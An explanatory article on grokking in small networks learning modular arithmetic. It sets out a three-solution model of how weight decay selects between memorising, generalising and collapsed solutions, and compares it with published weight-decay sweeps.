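# Memorising and generalising solutions under weight decay: a competition model and its three regimes

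## Memorisation, delayed generalisation and weight decay

A neural network can fit its training data by memorising the answers one by one or by learning a rule that produces them, but only the rule helps with examples outside the training data. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all of a network's parameters towards zero, influences which of these solutions a training run ends with. When weight decay is too low, small networks often stop at memorising, and when it is too high, they fit nothing. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) explains this pattern with a very small model that gives each of three candidate solutions a penalty depending on the weight decay, then selects the one with the lowest penalty.

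### Training loss and test accuracy

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the training loss, L, the average error on a set of examples with known answers. When the network has to pick one answer from a fixed list, the error is usually the cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The cross-entropy is zero when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples kept out of training.

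The held-out examples play no part in the training loss, so training and test scores can differ widely. In the standard demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in an image dataset with a random one and kept the training settings unchanged. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and since there was no rule to find, they can only have memorised the labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, explains that with k possible answers, one should expect such a network's test accuracy to be no more than 1/k, the score of random guessing. Yet *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks reach a low test error when trained on the true labels. A perfect training score is therefore compatible with either a memorising or a generalising solution.

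### The modular addition task

This is easier to study with modular addition than with images, because nobody can write down the rule that separates cats from dogs. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 96, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, here 97. For example, 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs. In Verma's experiments, a random half of them, about 4,700, are used for training and the rest for testing.

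The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 13 comes after 12. It has to learn how the symbols relate from the sums in its training data, which the first experimenters on such tasks compared to solving a Sudoku. The full table of sums is small enough to test the network on every entry left out of training.

A network that has learned nothing can give each of the 97 answers the same probability, as it does when all its parameters are zero. Its loss is then −ln(1/97) = ln 97, about 4.57, and its accuracy is about 1%. Loss can also exceed 4.57, because a network that is confident in a wrong answer to a sum gives the right answer a probability below 1/97.

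Storing the training half takes little capacity. One answer out of 97 takes log₂ 97, or 6.6 bits, so 4,700 answers take roughly 31,000 bits. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on random labels and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, 40,000 parameters would be enough. The smallest transformer in Verma's study has about 820,000, roughly twenty times as many. The comparison is rough because the two studies use transformers of different shapes, but the margin is wide. Song and Ye also found small models that generalised with no delay despite having more than enough capacity to memorise the data. They attribute this to models of that size needing fewer passes through the data to learn the rule than to store the answers.

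The internal structure of both kinds of solution is fairly well understood for this task. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes an explicit lookup table as a control, for p = 113. The table returns the correct answer for each of 3,830 training pairs and outputs zero for the remaining 8,939. All 113 answers tie on those remaining pairs, so breaking the tie at random gives an expected accuracy of 1/113, or 0.885%.

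The rule that real networks learn is stranger than schoolbook addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition with p = 113 and found that it adds by rotating around a circle, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The first layer turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and does the same with b. The middle layers combine the two by the school identity

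cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

together with its counterpart for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score that follows cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. The network does this at five values of w at once, so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those five frequencies, performance fell to chance; when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. No part of this mechanism refers to a particular pair, which is why it works equally well on pairs the network has never seen.

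### The first report of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that a network can settle on one kind of solution early in training and later switch to another. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols, on tables of this sort. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 rather than addition, with half of the table for training.

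Training accuracy was close to perfect before update 1,000, but the network showed very little sign of learning on the held-out half until around update 100,000. The held-out loss rose from around update 100 to around update 100,000. Held-out accuracy then began to climb, and it was near perfect close to update 1,000,000. Someone who had stopped the run at update 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that this network could only memorise.

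Power and colleagues used the name grokking for a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted time. With more data, the training and test curves tended to rise together. Near the lower limit, with 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations used for training, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

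Weight decay is not strictly necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues left it out of their famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin. But they used it in most of their other runs, and when they compared ways of helping the network to generalise, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Grokking on addition with weight decay is also much quicker. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed was trained on 30% of the pairs, fitted them early, and reached a test accuracy near 100% after around 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data, and in this run each epoch was one update).

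During the long plateau, the training loss is close to zero and can barely improve. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) ask in *A Survey on Grokking*, "if not the training loss, what drives generalization?" Weight decay is an obvious candidate when it is used.

### Weight decay as a penalty and as a shrinkage

There are two ways to describe weight decay. The first adds a penalty to the loss, so that training lowers a penalised cost

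J = L + λΩ.

Here Ω is the complexity of the solution, and λ, the strength of the weight decay, sets how much complexity counts against fit. For weight decay, Ω is half the squared length of the parameter vector θ, or half the sum of the squared parameters. The factor of one half only simplifies the derivative. If two solutions have the same training loss, the one with smaller parameters has the lower total loss.

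The second description leaves the loss alone and changes the update. At each step, training moves the parameters a little way down the slope of the loss and also multiplies all of them by a number slightly below one:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

The learning rate η sets the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values in the addition run just described, weight decay removes a thousandth of each parameter at each update. A parameter whose loss gradient stayed at zero would halve in about 690 updates, or about 69,000 if λ were 0.01.

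For plain gradient descent, adding the penalty and shrinking the weights are the same procedure. The gradient of the penalty λΩ is λθ, so a step of size η on J subtracts η∇L and ηλθ from θ, which is the shrinking update. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) states this equivalence as a well-known fact, but its λ is the whole fraction removed per step, written ηλ here.

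The shrinking form also helps show why weight decay could matter so late in a run. Early on, the gradient of the loss is much larger than the decay term, −ηλθ. Once the network fits its training data, that gradient is nearly zero, and the decay term makes up most of each update. Many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, so the parameters drift slowly towards smaller settings that still fit. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarises a theoretical analysis by Boursier and colleagues along these lines, in which a later, smaller solution replaces an early, large one that fitted the data but generalised poorly. Whether the smaller solution is also the one that generalises depends on the task.

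The equivalence fails for AdamW, the optimiser that most grokking experiments on transformers use. AdamW is a variant of Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps a running record of how large each parameter's gradients have been and divides each step by it, so that parameters with large gradients do not move disproportionately far. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient in the same way, and parameters with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, divides only the gradient of the loss without the penalty and shrinks every parameter by the same fraction ηλ. They proved that no choice of penalty strength makes the two versions agree in general, because Adam does not rescale all parameters equally. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) gives the same warning about gradient descent with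 momentum, which builds each step partly from earlier ones. The penalised cost J is therefore exactly what plain gradient descent works to lower, but only an approximate guide to a run with AdamW.

### Memorising, generalising and collapsed solutions

The competition model sorts the possible results of training into three kinds by their behaviour on the two halves of the table.

| Solution | On training pairs | On held-out pairs |
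|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Nearly all right, loss near zero | Mostly wrong |
| Generalising | Nearly all right, loss near zero | Nearly all right |
| Collapsed | Mostly wrong, loss up to about ln 97 | Mostly wrong |

A network that has only memorised its training pairs can still score well above chance on the test pairs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network on a fifth of the sums modulo 97. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs at update 1,000, but 99% on the test pairs only at update 33,000. In between, its test accuracy stayed at about 19.9%, which they describe as near chance, although chance is about 1%. The likely explanation is that their network begins by adding its representations of a and b, so it must give the same answer to 3 + 8 as to 8 + 3. Because a fifth of the pairs are in the training set, about a fifth of the test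 pairs have their mirror image there, and a network of this design can score 20% on the test from stored answers alone.

The collapsed solution, the least familiar of the three, has parameters so small that the network cannot represent the training data. If every parameter is zero, the network assigns equal probability to every answer. Some runs collapse after fitting the data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) labels a run as "forgetting" when its training accuracy passes 90% but ends below that level. In one example, on addition modulo 23, training accuracy peaked at 94.8% and finished at 20.4%. Other runs never fit the data, which is weaker evidence of collapse because a badly chosen learning rate could produce the same result.

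A memorising solution and a generalising one can have the same training loss, so any preference between them has to come from the size of their parameters. A collapsed solution has the smallest parameters but a much higher loss. For a given λ, which of the three does weight decay favour, and how many updates does that solution take to appear?

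## The three-candidate model and its two thresholds

If each of the three solutions is described by two fixed numbers, its training loss L and its complexity Ω, then its penalised loss J = L + λΩ is a straight line in λ. Weight decay favours the solution whose line is lowest at the given λ. Verma derives the consequences in Theorem A1, a short result in the appendix.

### Theorem A1 and its proof

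Let M, G and C stand for the memorising, generalising and collapsed solutions. Verma assumes that their losses and complexities come in this order:

L_M ≤ L_G < L_C and Ω_C < Ω_G < Ω_M.

So M fits the training data at least as well as G, and C fits it worst, but C is the simplest of the three and M is the most complex. A solution wins at a given λ if it has the lowest penalised cost.

Take M and G. M is cheaper when

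L_M + λΩ_M < L_G + λΩ_G.

Collecting the λ terms gives λ(Ω_M − Ω_G) < L_G − L_M. The bracket is positive, so M is cheaper than G exactly when λ is below

λ_MG = (L_G − L_M) / (Ω_M − Ω_G).

The numerator is the extra loss that comes with G, and the denominator is the complexity that G saves. The threshold is therefore the price per unit of complexity at which the saving just makes up for the worse fit. The same steps for G and C give

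λ_GC = (L_C − L_G) / (Ω_G − Ω_C),

with G cheaper below this value and C cheaper above it. The theorem has one further condition, λ_MG < λ_GC. If it holds, M is cheaper than G below λ_MG, G is cheaper than both of the others between the two values, and C is cheaper than G above λ_GC. So λ_MG is the model's lower threshold and λ_GC its upper threshold.

For very small and very large λ, this statement compares the winner only with G. To show that M also beats C at the low end, and C beats M at the high end, one needs the value at which M and C tie:

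λ_MC = (L_C − L_M) / (Ω_M − Ω_C).

The numerator is the sum of L_G − L_M and L_C − L_G. By the definitions of the two thresholds, these equal λ_MG(Ω_M − Ω_G) and λ_GC(Ω_G − Ω_C), so

λ_MC = [λ_MG(Ω_M − Ω_G) + λ_GC(Ω_G − Ω_C)] / (Ω_M − Ω_C).

λ_MC is a weighted average of the two thresholds with positive weights, so it lies strictly between them. M therefore beats both C and G below λ_MG, and C beats both M and G above λ_GC, so each interval has one overall winner. On a task with no rule to find, such as random labels, only M and C compete, and the winner changes from M to C at λ_MC.

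Verma also wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and left no step unproven. The proof shows that the regimes follow from the assumed ordering and the condition on the thresholds. Whether the solutions real networks find have losses and complexities in that order is an empirical question, and Verma states that the Lean proofs do not cover the empirical claims about regimes.

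### An example with invented numbers

Suppose M has loss 0 and complexity 100, G has loss 0.02 and complexity 40, and C has loss 4.57 and complexity 0. C's loss is that of a network that gives all 97 answers equal probability. The other numbers are made up. The lower threshold is 0.02/60, or about 0.00033, and the upper threshold is 4.55/40, or about 0.114.

| Weight decay λ | Cost of M | Cost of G | Cost of C | Winner |
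|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 4.57 | M |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 4.57 | G |
| 0.2 | 20.00 | 8.02 | 4.57 | C |

M and C tie at λ = 0.0457, where both have a total loss of 4.57. This tie would not be visible in training, because G has a total loss of only 1.85 there.

The lower threshold is harder to estimate than the upper one. It depends on the difference between two losses that are both close to zero, so small errors in either change it a lot. If the loss of G were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the lower threshold would fall tenfold, to 0.000033, while the upper one would barely change. The upper threshold is close to 4.57/Ω_G whenever the rule fits well, so it depends mainly on how complex the rule is. A more complex rule raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one. With Ω_G = 80, G wins only between 0.001 and 0.057.

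### The geometry of the three points

The condition λ_MG < λ_GC can be pictured on a graph with complexity on the horizontal axis and training loss on the vertical axis, where each candidate is a point. C is high on the left, M is low on the right, and G is somewhere between them. Points with the same penalised cost lie on a straight line with slope −λ, and a lower line means a lower cost. The winner is the first of the three points that a line with this slope touches as it moves up from below.

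As λ grows from very small to very large, the line tilts from almost flat, where it touches M, the lowest point, to almost vertical, where it touches C, the leftmost point. It touches G on the way only if G lies below the straight line joining M and C. In the example, G has a complexity of 40 and a loss of 0.02, far below the loss of 2.74 on the line joining M and C at that complexity.

Giving G a loss of 3 and leaving its complexity at 40 moves it above the line. A network would have roughly this loss if its rule covered a third of the training sums and it gave all answers equal probability on the rest. The formulas now give λ_MG = 0.05 and λ_GC = 0.039, which are in the wrong order. At λ = 0.045 the penalised losses of M, G and C are 4.50, 4.80 and 4.57, and at λ = 0.047 they are 4.70, 4.88 and 4.57. The winner changes directly from M to C at λ = 0.0457, and G never wins, although it is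 simpler than M and fits better than C.

A rule that fits the training data well is unlikely to be skipped in this way. With a loss of 0.02, G stays below the line unless its complexity exceeds 99.6, which is almost that of M. So if networks on a task with a learnable rule went directly from memorising to collapse, the explanation within the model would be that the rule fits poorly or is barely less complex than memorising. If neither were true, the cause would be something the model leaves out, such as runs that were too short.

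### The same result in multi-objective optimisation

Researchers who study decisions with conflicting goals have long known this picture. Reiners, Klamroth and Stiglmayr (2020), in *Efficient and Sparse Neural Networks by Pruning Weights*, treat training loss L and network complexity Ω as two separate goals. They note that minimising L + λΩ is the same as minimising the weighted sum (1 − μ)L + μΩ with μ = λ/(1 + λ). For any positive λ the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no other solution improves one goal without worsening the other. With μ = 1 only complexity counts, and they observe that training then usually ends with all weights at zero.

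The converse fails because some Pareto optimal solutions do not minimise any weighted sum with positive weights. Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019) explain this in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, calling these solutions unsupported and the others supported. Geometrically, supported points lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points (*ParetoChat*, 2026). A G above the line from M to C lies inside that boundary, so it is unsupported.

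Such a G can still be a sensible compromise. A hard cap of 50 on complexity, instead of a penalty, would exclude M and select G, whose loss of 3 is lower than C's 4.57. *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (2023) makes the general point that methods designed for several objectives may find regularised solutions that varying λ misses. So a solution may exist even if its regime is absent from a weight-decay sweep.

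The geometry also extends to any number of candidates. As λ rises, the winners are the corners of the hull's lower-left boundary, taken from right to left, and each corner wins on its own interval of λ.

### Abrupt and gradual changes

In physics, a phase transition is a qualitative change at a critical value of some quantity, such as water boiling at a critical temperature. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) applies this idea to L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the parameters to the loss. It classifies transitions by how the lowest achievable penalised loss changes with the strength of the penalty. A transition is first-order if this minimum is continuous but its slope jumps, and second-order if the slope is also continuous but its rate of change jumps.

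Both thresholds of the three-candidate model are first-order by this definition. The slope of the lowest cost is the complexity of the candidate that achieves it, which in the example drops from 100 to 40 and then to 0. These drops are abrupt because the model can only switch between three fixed candidates. Real networks can shrink their parameters by any amount, so the model does not show whether they would also jump.

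For linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, the answer depends on depth. Ziyin and Ueda proved that there is no transition without a hidden layer, a second-order one with a single hidden layer, and a first-order one with two or more. A chain of n equal weights w shows why. Its output strength is s = wⁿ, and suppose that the data call for s = 1. Take the loss as ½(s − 1)² and the complexity as half the sum of the squared weights, or (n/2)s^(2/n). Setting the derivative of the penalised cost to zero gives

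s − 1 + λs^(2/n − 1) = 0.

| Weights in the chain | Best s as λ rises | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden layer) | 1/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero | None |
| 2 (one hidden layer) | 1 − λ, reaching zero at λ = 1 | Second-order |
| 3 (two hidden layers) | Falls from 1 to ½, then jumps to zero at λ ≈ 0.397 | First-order |

With three weights, halving all of them cuts the output to an eighth but the complexity only to a quarter, so a weak output needs more complexity per unit of strength than a strong one. In the plane of complexity and loss, the possible solutions therefore form a curve with a dent next to C. Every solution with s between 0 and ½ lies in the dent, and the sliding line skips them all, just as it skipped G above. Seoane and Solé (2015) show in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* that, in general, a dent in the set of best compromises produces a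 first-order transition, while a set that stops abruptly at one end, as it does for two weights, produces a second-order one.

Networks trained on richer data can jump many times in this way. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (*Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, 2026) solved deep linear networks with many inputs and outputs and found one transition for each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. With two or more hidden layers, each transition is a crossing of penalised costs like those in Theorem A1. Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, 2025) found similar jumps in nonlinear networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They raised the penalty in small steps, retraining each time from the previous network, and saw five pronounced jumps. The network's accuracy on particular digits changed at each jump. Three networks trained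 from different starting points jumped at the same distances from zero.

These results support the general mechanism of the upper threshold, in which a network's fit worsens abruptly when the penalty gets too strong. They also suggest that the model may need more than one collapsed solution, because a network can lose its abilities one at a time. They provide less evidence about the lower threshold, since the studies do not compare a memorising solution with a generalising one.

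### When a regime disappears

If M and G have the same training loss, the numerator of λ_MG is zero, and so is the lower threshold. Any positive weight decay then favours G. At λ = 0.000001, for instance, an M with training loss 0 and complexity 100 has a total loss of 0.0001, while a G with training loss 0 and complexity 40 has a total loss of 0.00004. They tie only at λ = 0. The model therefore has no memorising regime in this case, yet networks do stop at memorising under small positive weight decay. In Verma's main experiment, this happens below about λ = 0.016. If the training losses really are equal, the final total losses cannot explain this, and an obvious possibility is that the runs were too short.

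In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compare solutions whose losses are nearly equal and close to zero. They rank these solutions by a measure of the shape of the loss around them rather than by parameter size. In their account, this ranking determines which solution is statistically preferred, and training dynamics determine when the network switches.

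The middle regime can also disappear if there are too few training examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorising requires larger parameters as the dataset grows, while using a rule does not. A network that already gets a new training example right needs no change, but one that gets it wrong has to store another answer, which takes larger parameters. M therefore needs larger parameters for nearly every new example, and G for none.

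In the example, let the complexity of M be the number of training examples divided by 47, which gives 100 for 4,700 examples. Linear growth is a simplifying assumption. G and C are unchanged.

| Training examples | Complexity of M | G wins for λ between |
|---|---|---|
| 4,700 | 100 | 0.00033 and 0.114 |
| 2,820 | 60 | 0.001 and 0.114 |
| 2,115 | 45 | 0.004 and 0.114 |
| 1,927 | 41 | 0.02 and 0.114 |
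| 1,880 | 40 | Nowhere |
| 1,410 | 30 | Nowhere |

As the number of examples falls, the lower threshold rises, while the upper one stays fixed because it does not involve M. They meet at about 1,888 examples. Most of the narrowing happens just before they meet. Going from 4,700 examples to 1,927 still leaves G a wide interval, and removing another 39 closes it. With fewer examples, increasing weight decay leads directly from memorising to collapse. At 1,880 examples and below, M is no more complex than G and fits better, so G has no advantage. Varma and colleagues add that when the set of possible inputs is small, even the complete set may hold too few examples for the rule to be less complex than memorising.

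In the three-candidate model, stronger weight decay should let a network generalise from less data, whereas Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. In the example, M and G have equal complexity at the critical size of 1,880 examples. But G has a slightly higher loss, so the two reach equal penalised cost only at 1,880 + 0.94/λ examples, which is 1,974 for λ = 0.01 and 2,820 for λ = 0.001.

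The disagreement comes from treating each candidate as a fixed point. Under cross-entropy, a network that gets every training answer right can lower its loss further by enlarging its parameters, which makes it more confident. Memorising and generalising are therefore two curves in the plane, each running from small parameters and a moderate loss to large parameters and a tiny loss. If G can reach every loss that M reaches, but with smaller parameters, then G achieves a lower penalised loss than M at every positive λ. For a lower threshold above zero to exist, M must have some advantage that G cannot match by growing, such as reaching very low losses with smaller parameters. Theorem A1 assumes this advantage when L_M is less than L_G.

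### What the theorem leaves out

A network can contain both a lookup table (M) and a rule (G) and add their outputs. Varma and colleagues show in a simplified model that such a blend sometimes has the lowest regularised loss. A blend is another point in the plane. If it had a loss of 0.005 and a complexity of 60, it would lie below the line from M to G and have the lowest regularised loss for λ between 0.000125 and 0.00075. Test accuracy could then rise in steps as λ grows, instead of in the single jump that the three-candidate model predicts.

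The theorem also doesn't account for time or the starting point. In the chain of three weights, the collapsed solution becomes the global minimum at λ ≈ 0.397, but the working solution remains a local minimum up to λ ≈ 0.472. Between these values, a network already at the working solution stays there under gradient descent with small steps. The collapsed solution, s = 0, is a local minimum for every positive λ, so a network that starts there never leaves without some random disturbance, even when λ is below 0.397.

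Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long such a network can stay stuck. They trained linear networks with two hidden layers on data containing two patterns, at a penalty strength for which learning both patterns gives the lowest total loss, including the penalty. Networks that started from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs. Networks that had already settled into learning only one pattern took about 5,500 epochs, until the randomness of small-batch training carried them over the barrier. Networks that had settled into learning neither took more than 10,000. Ersoy and Wiesner put the networks in these states on purpose, and linear networks cannot memorise the data in this task, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary grokking has this cause. It does show that knowing which solution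 has the lowest total loss is not enough to predict which solution a run of fixed length will reach.

The optimiser's settings can matter as much as the costs. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks were trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. Adam reached a generalising solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a non-generalising one at 0.005. The non-generalising solution scored higher on the quantity that training maximises in the paper's theory, but the smaller steps at the lower learning rates kept the network near the generalising one.

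A more basic problem with AdamW is that the formula, given Verma's own numbers, puts the upper threshold too low. In the run that Verma analyses most closely, with λ = 1, the parameter norm levels off at about 28. Verma uses the norm as the complexity there, so the penalty on this network is about 28, while a network of zeros would have a total loss of only 4.57. The upper threshold should therefore be near 4.57/28, or 0.16, yet Verma's small networks learn the rule reliably at λ = 1 and λ = 2. Using half the squared norm as the complexity makes the mismatch larger.

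The likely explanation is that AdamW rescales the loss gradient, so even a very small gradient can counteract the decay almost as strongly as a large one. The penalised cost does not include this rescaling, so the λ in Theorem A1 is on a different scale from the λ set in AdamW. The order of the regimes may carry over to AdamW, but the threshold values do not.

Even for plain gradient descent, the formulas would not help anyone choose λ before training. They require the losses and complexities of all three solutions, which usually come from training networks that reach each solution. Verma therefore calls the thresholds "existence statements" that do not predict the critical weight decay. Finding where the regimes lie for a particular network requires training it at many values of λ.

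## Weight-decay sweeps on modular arithmetic

If the three-candidate model describes real training, networks trained on a task with a learnable rule should memorise at low weight decay, generalise at intermediate values and collapse at high ones. A weight-decay sweep tests this by training the same network many times at different values of λ. Verma ran such a sweep alongside Theorem A1 and saw the three outcomes in the predicted order. Other sweeps also find that stronger weight decay helps networks to generalise, at least up to a point, but their estimates of the lower boundary, between memorising and generalising, range from below 0.01 to about 1.

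### The lower boundary in Verma's main sweep

The main sweep used Verma's smallest transformer, which has four layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which set how much weight the network gives to each input symbol. Verma trained the model on addition modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 examples. The sweep covered 13 values of λ with 10 to 30 random seeds each, 210 runs in total.

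A run counted as having grokked if its test accuracy reached 99%. No delay was required, so a network that learned the rule as quickly as it fit the training data also counted. In total, 140 runs met this criterion. Almost none did at the lowest weight decays, compared with 90–100% between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.

To locate the boundary, Verma fitted a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

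share of runs that generalise = 1 / (1 + (λ_c/λ)^k).

Half of the runs generalise at λ = λ_c, and k sets how steep the rise is. The best fit was λ_c = 0.0158. Verma refitted the curve to random resamples of the runs and obtained a 95% interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200 for λ_c.

Under Theorem A1, the same solution wins in every run at a given λ, but near the measured boundary, different solutions win in runs with the same λ and different seeds. The fitted λ_c is therefore the middle of a transition, and the theorem does not explain its width.

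Another of Verma's experiments suggests that the boundary may be lower than 0.0158. In that experiment, which studied the effect of resetting some attention heads during training, Verma trained ten control networks without resets at λ = 0.015. All ten generalised, although the fitted curve gives each slightly less than an even chance of doing so. At even odds, all ten would generalise about one time in a thousand.

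### Other operations and architectures

Verma then repeated the sweep with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using the same small transformer and a medium one with 19 million parameters. The sweep covered seven weight decays from 0.003 to 0.07 with five seeds per setting, for a total of 280 runs of 10,000 epochs each. The share of runs that generalised rose from 7 of 40 at λ = 0.003 to 40 of 40 at λ = 0.07.

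With the four operations pooled, the boundary was 0.0077 for the small transformer (interval 0.0056 to 0.0106) and 0.0128 for the medium one (0.0076 to 0.0194). The intervals overlap, so Verma draws no conclusion about the effect of size. But the small transformer's interval does not overlap the one from the main sweep, even though the main sweep used the same network.

Verma attributes this gap to protocol, because the second experiment pooled four operations and used different values of λ. But pooling should have raised the boundary. Networks learned addition in more than 70% of these runs and subtraction in only 49%, so addition alone would probably have given a boundary even lower than 0.0077. The values of λ and the length of the runs remain possible explanations.

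The same seven weight decays were also used to train three architectures without attention on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds per architecture at each weight decay. The three were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of layers; an LSTM, which reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a memory; and Mamba, a more recent design that also processes a sequence step by step.

| Weight decay λ | MLP runs that generalised | LSTM | Mamba |
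|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 or less | None | None | None |
| 0.015 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.02 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.03 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.07 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fitted boundary | 0.0511 | 0.0365 | 0.0144 |

The transition is much sharper for Mamba than for the LSTM. In Verma's fitted curves, the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90% when λ increases by about a quarter for Mamba and when it nearly doubles for the LSTM.

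These results show that the transition does not depend on attention. They are only a weak test of the competition model, because losses and complexities could differ between architectures, and the model is compatible with any boundary until someone measures these quantities. The architectures also differ in size, with 7.7 million parameters in the LSTM and just under one million in the Mamba network. Verma advises finding the boundary separately for each architecture and offers no mechanism for the differences.

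### A boundary near λ = 1

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, reports a much higher boundary. The networks were MLPs with two hidden layers, learning either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria varied four settings:

- the width of the layers (128, 256 or 512)
- the share of the table used for training (30%, 50%, 70% or 97%)
- the learning rate (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03)
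- the weight decay (0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3)

With the two tasks, this gives 384 combinations. Most had a single seed, and each run could last up to 150,000 updates. Training diverged in 28 runs, and 297 of the remaining 356 reached test accuracy above 95%.

Nearly all configurations generalised at weight decays of λ = 1 and λ = 3, whatever the learning rate, but fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures a critical weight decay near 1. Below it, memorising would be a stable end point of training, and generalisation would be "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration".

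Kataria's own counts do not support such a strong claim. Only 192 of the 384 configurations used λ = 1 or λ = 3, so at least 105 of the 297 successful runs used λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.3. Kataria also retrained one network at λ = 0.1 with five seeds, and all five runs generalised, after about 13,000 updates on average. The sweep was also limited to 150,000 updates per run, so it cannot show what would happen with longer training.

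Much of the disagreement with Verma comes from how each defines the boundary. Verma puts it where half of the runs generalise, and Kataria puts it roughly where almost all of them do. At least 105 of the 192 configurations with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 succeeded, so if the share rises with λ, more than half succeeded at 0.3. Verma's definition would therefore put Kataria's boundary below 0.3, much closer to the 0.0511 that Verma found for an MLP.

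### Time to generalise and the length of the run

Above the boundary, stronger weight decay makes networks generalise sooner. In Verma's main sweep, the time to reach the criterion fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 epochs at λ = 2. Verma summarises the fall with the formula

t ∝ (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757).

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the formula gives an 11-fold reduction in the delay, close to the 13-fold reduction in the data. It makes the delay infinite at the boundary, but Verma fitted it to only a few weight decays and presents the exponent as a description, without a theory to explain it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also reports that, among 20 more transformer runs with λ between 0 and 2, those that generalised tended to do so earlier when weight decay was stronger.

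Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, gave networks with weak weight decay much more time. Xu trained transformers with about 300,000 parameters to add and multiply modulo 97 at once, on half of the pairs. The two tasks shared all layers except the last. As in Verma's runs, the learning rate was 0.001 and the batches had 512 examples. Xu recorded the first update at which test accuracy reached 90%, provided that it later stayed at 98%. These are the averages for addition over three seeds:

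| Weight decay λ | Updates until addition generalised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 |
| 0 | Never |

Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 slightly more than doubled the time, but halving it from 1 to 0.5 added only 22%. Xu therefore distinguishes a fast regime at λ of 0.5 and above from a slow one at 0.3 and below, and suggests a critical weight decay near 0.3. The networks generalise on both sides of this value, so it is neither of the thresholds in Theorem A1.

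The table also shows how much the measured lower boundary can depend on run length. Xu allowed 30,000 updates at λ = 1 and 250,000 at λ = 0.1. If every run had stopped at 30,000, the networks with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 would have counted as memorising, and the boundary would have seemed to be near 0.3. With the longer runs, every positive weight decay in the sweep led to generalisation.

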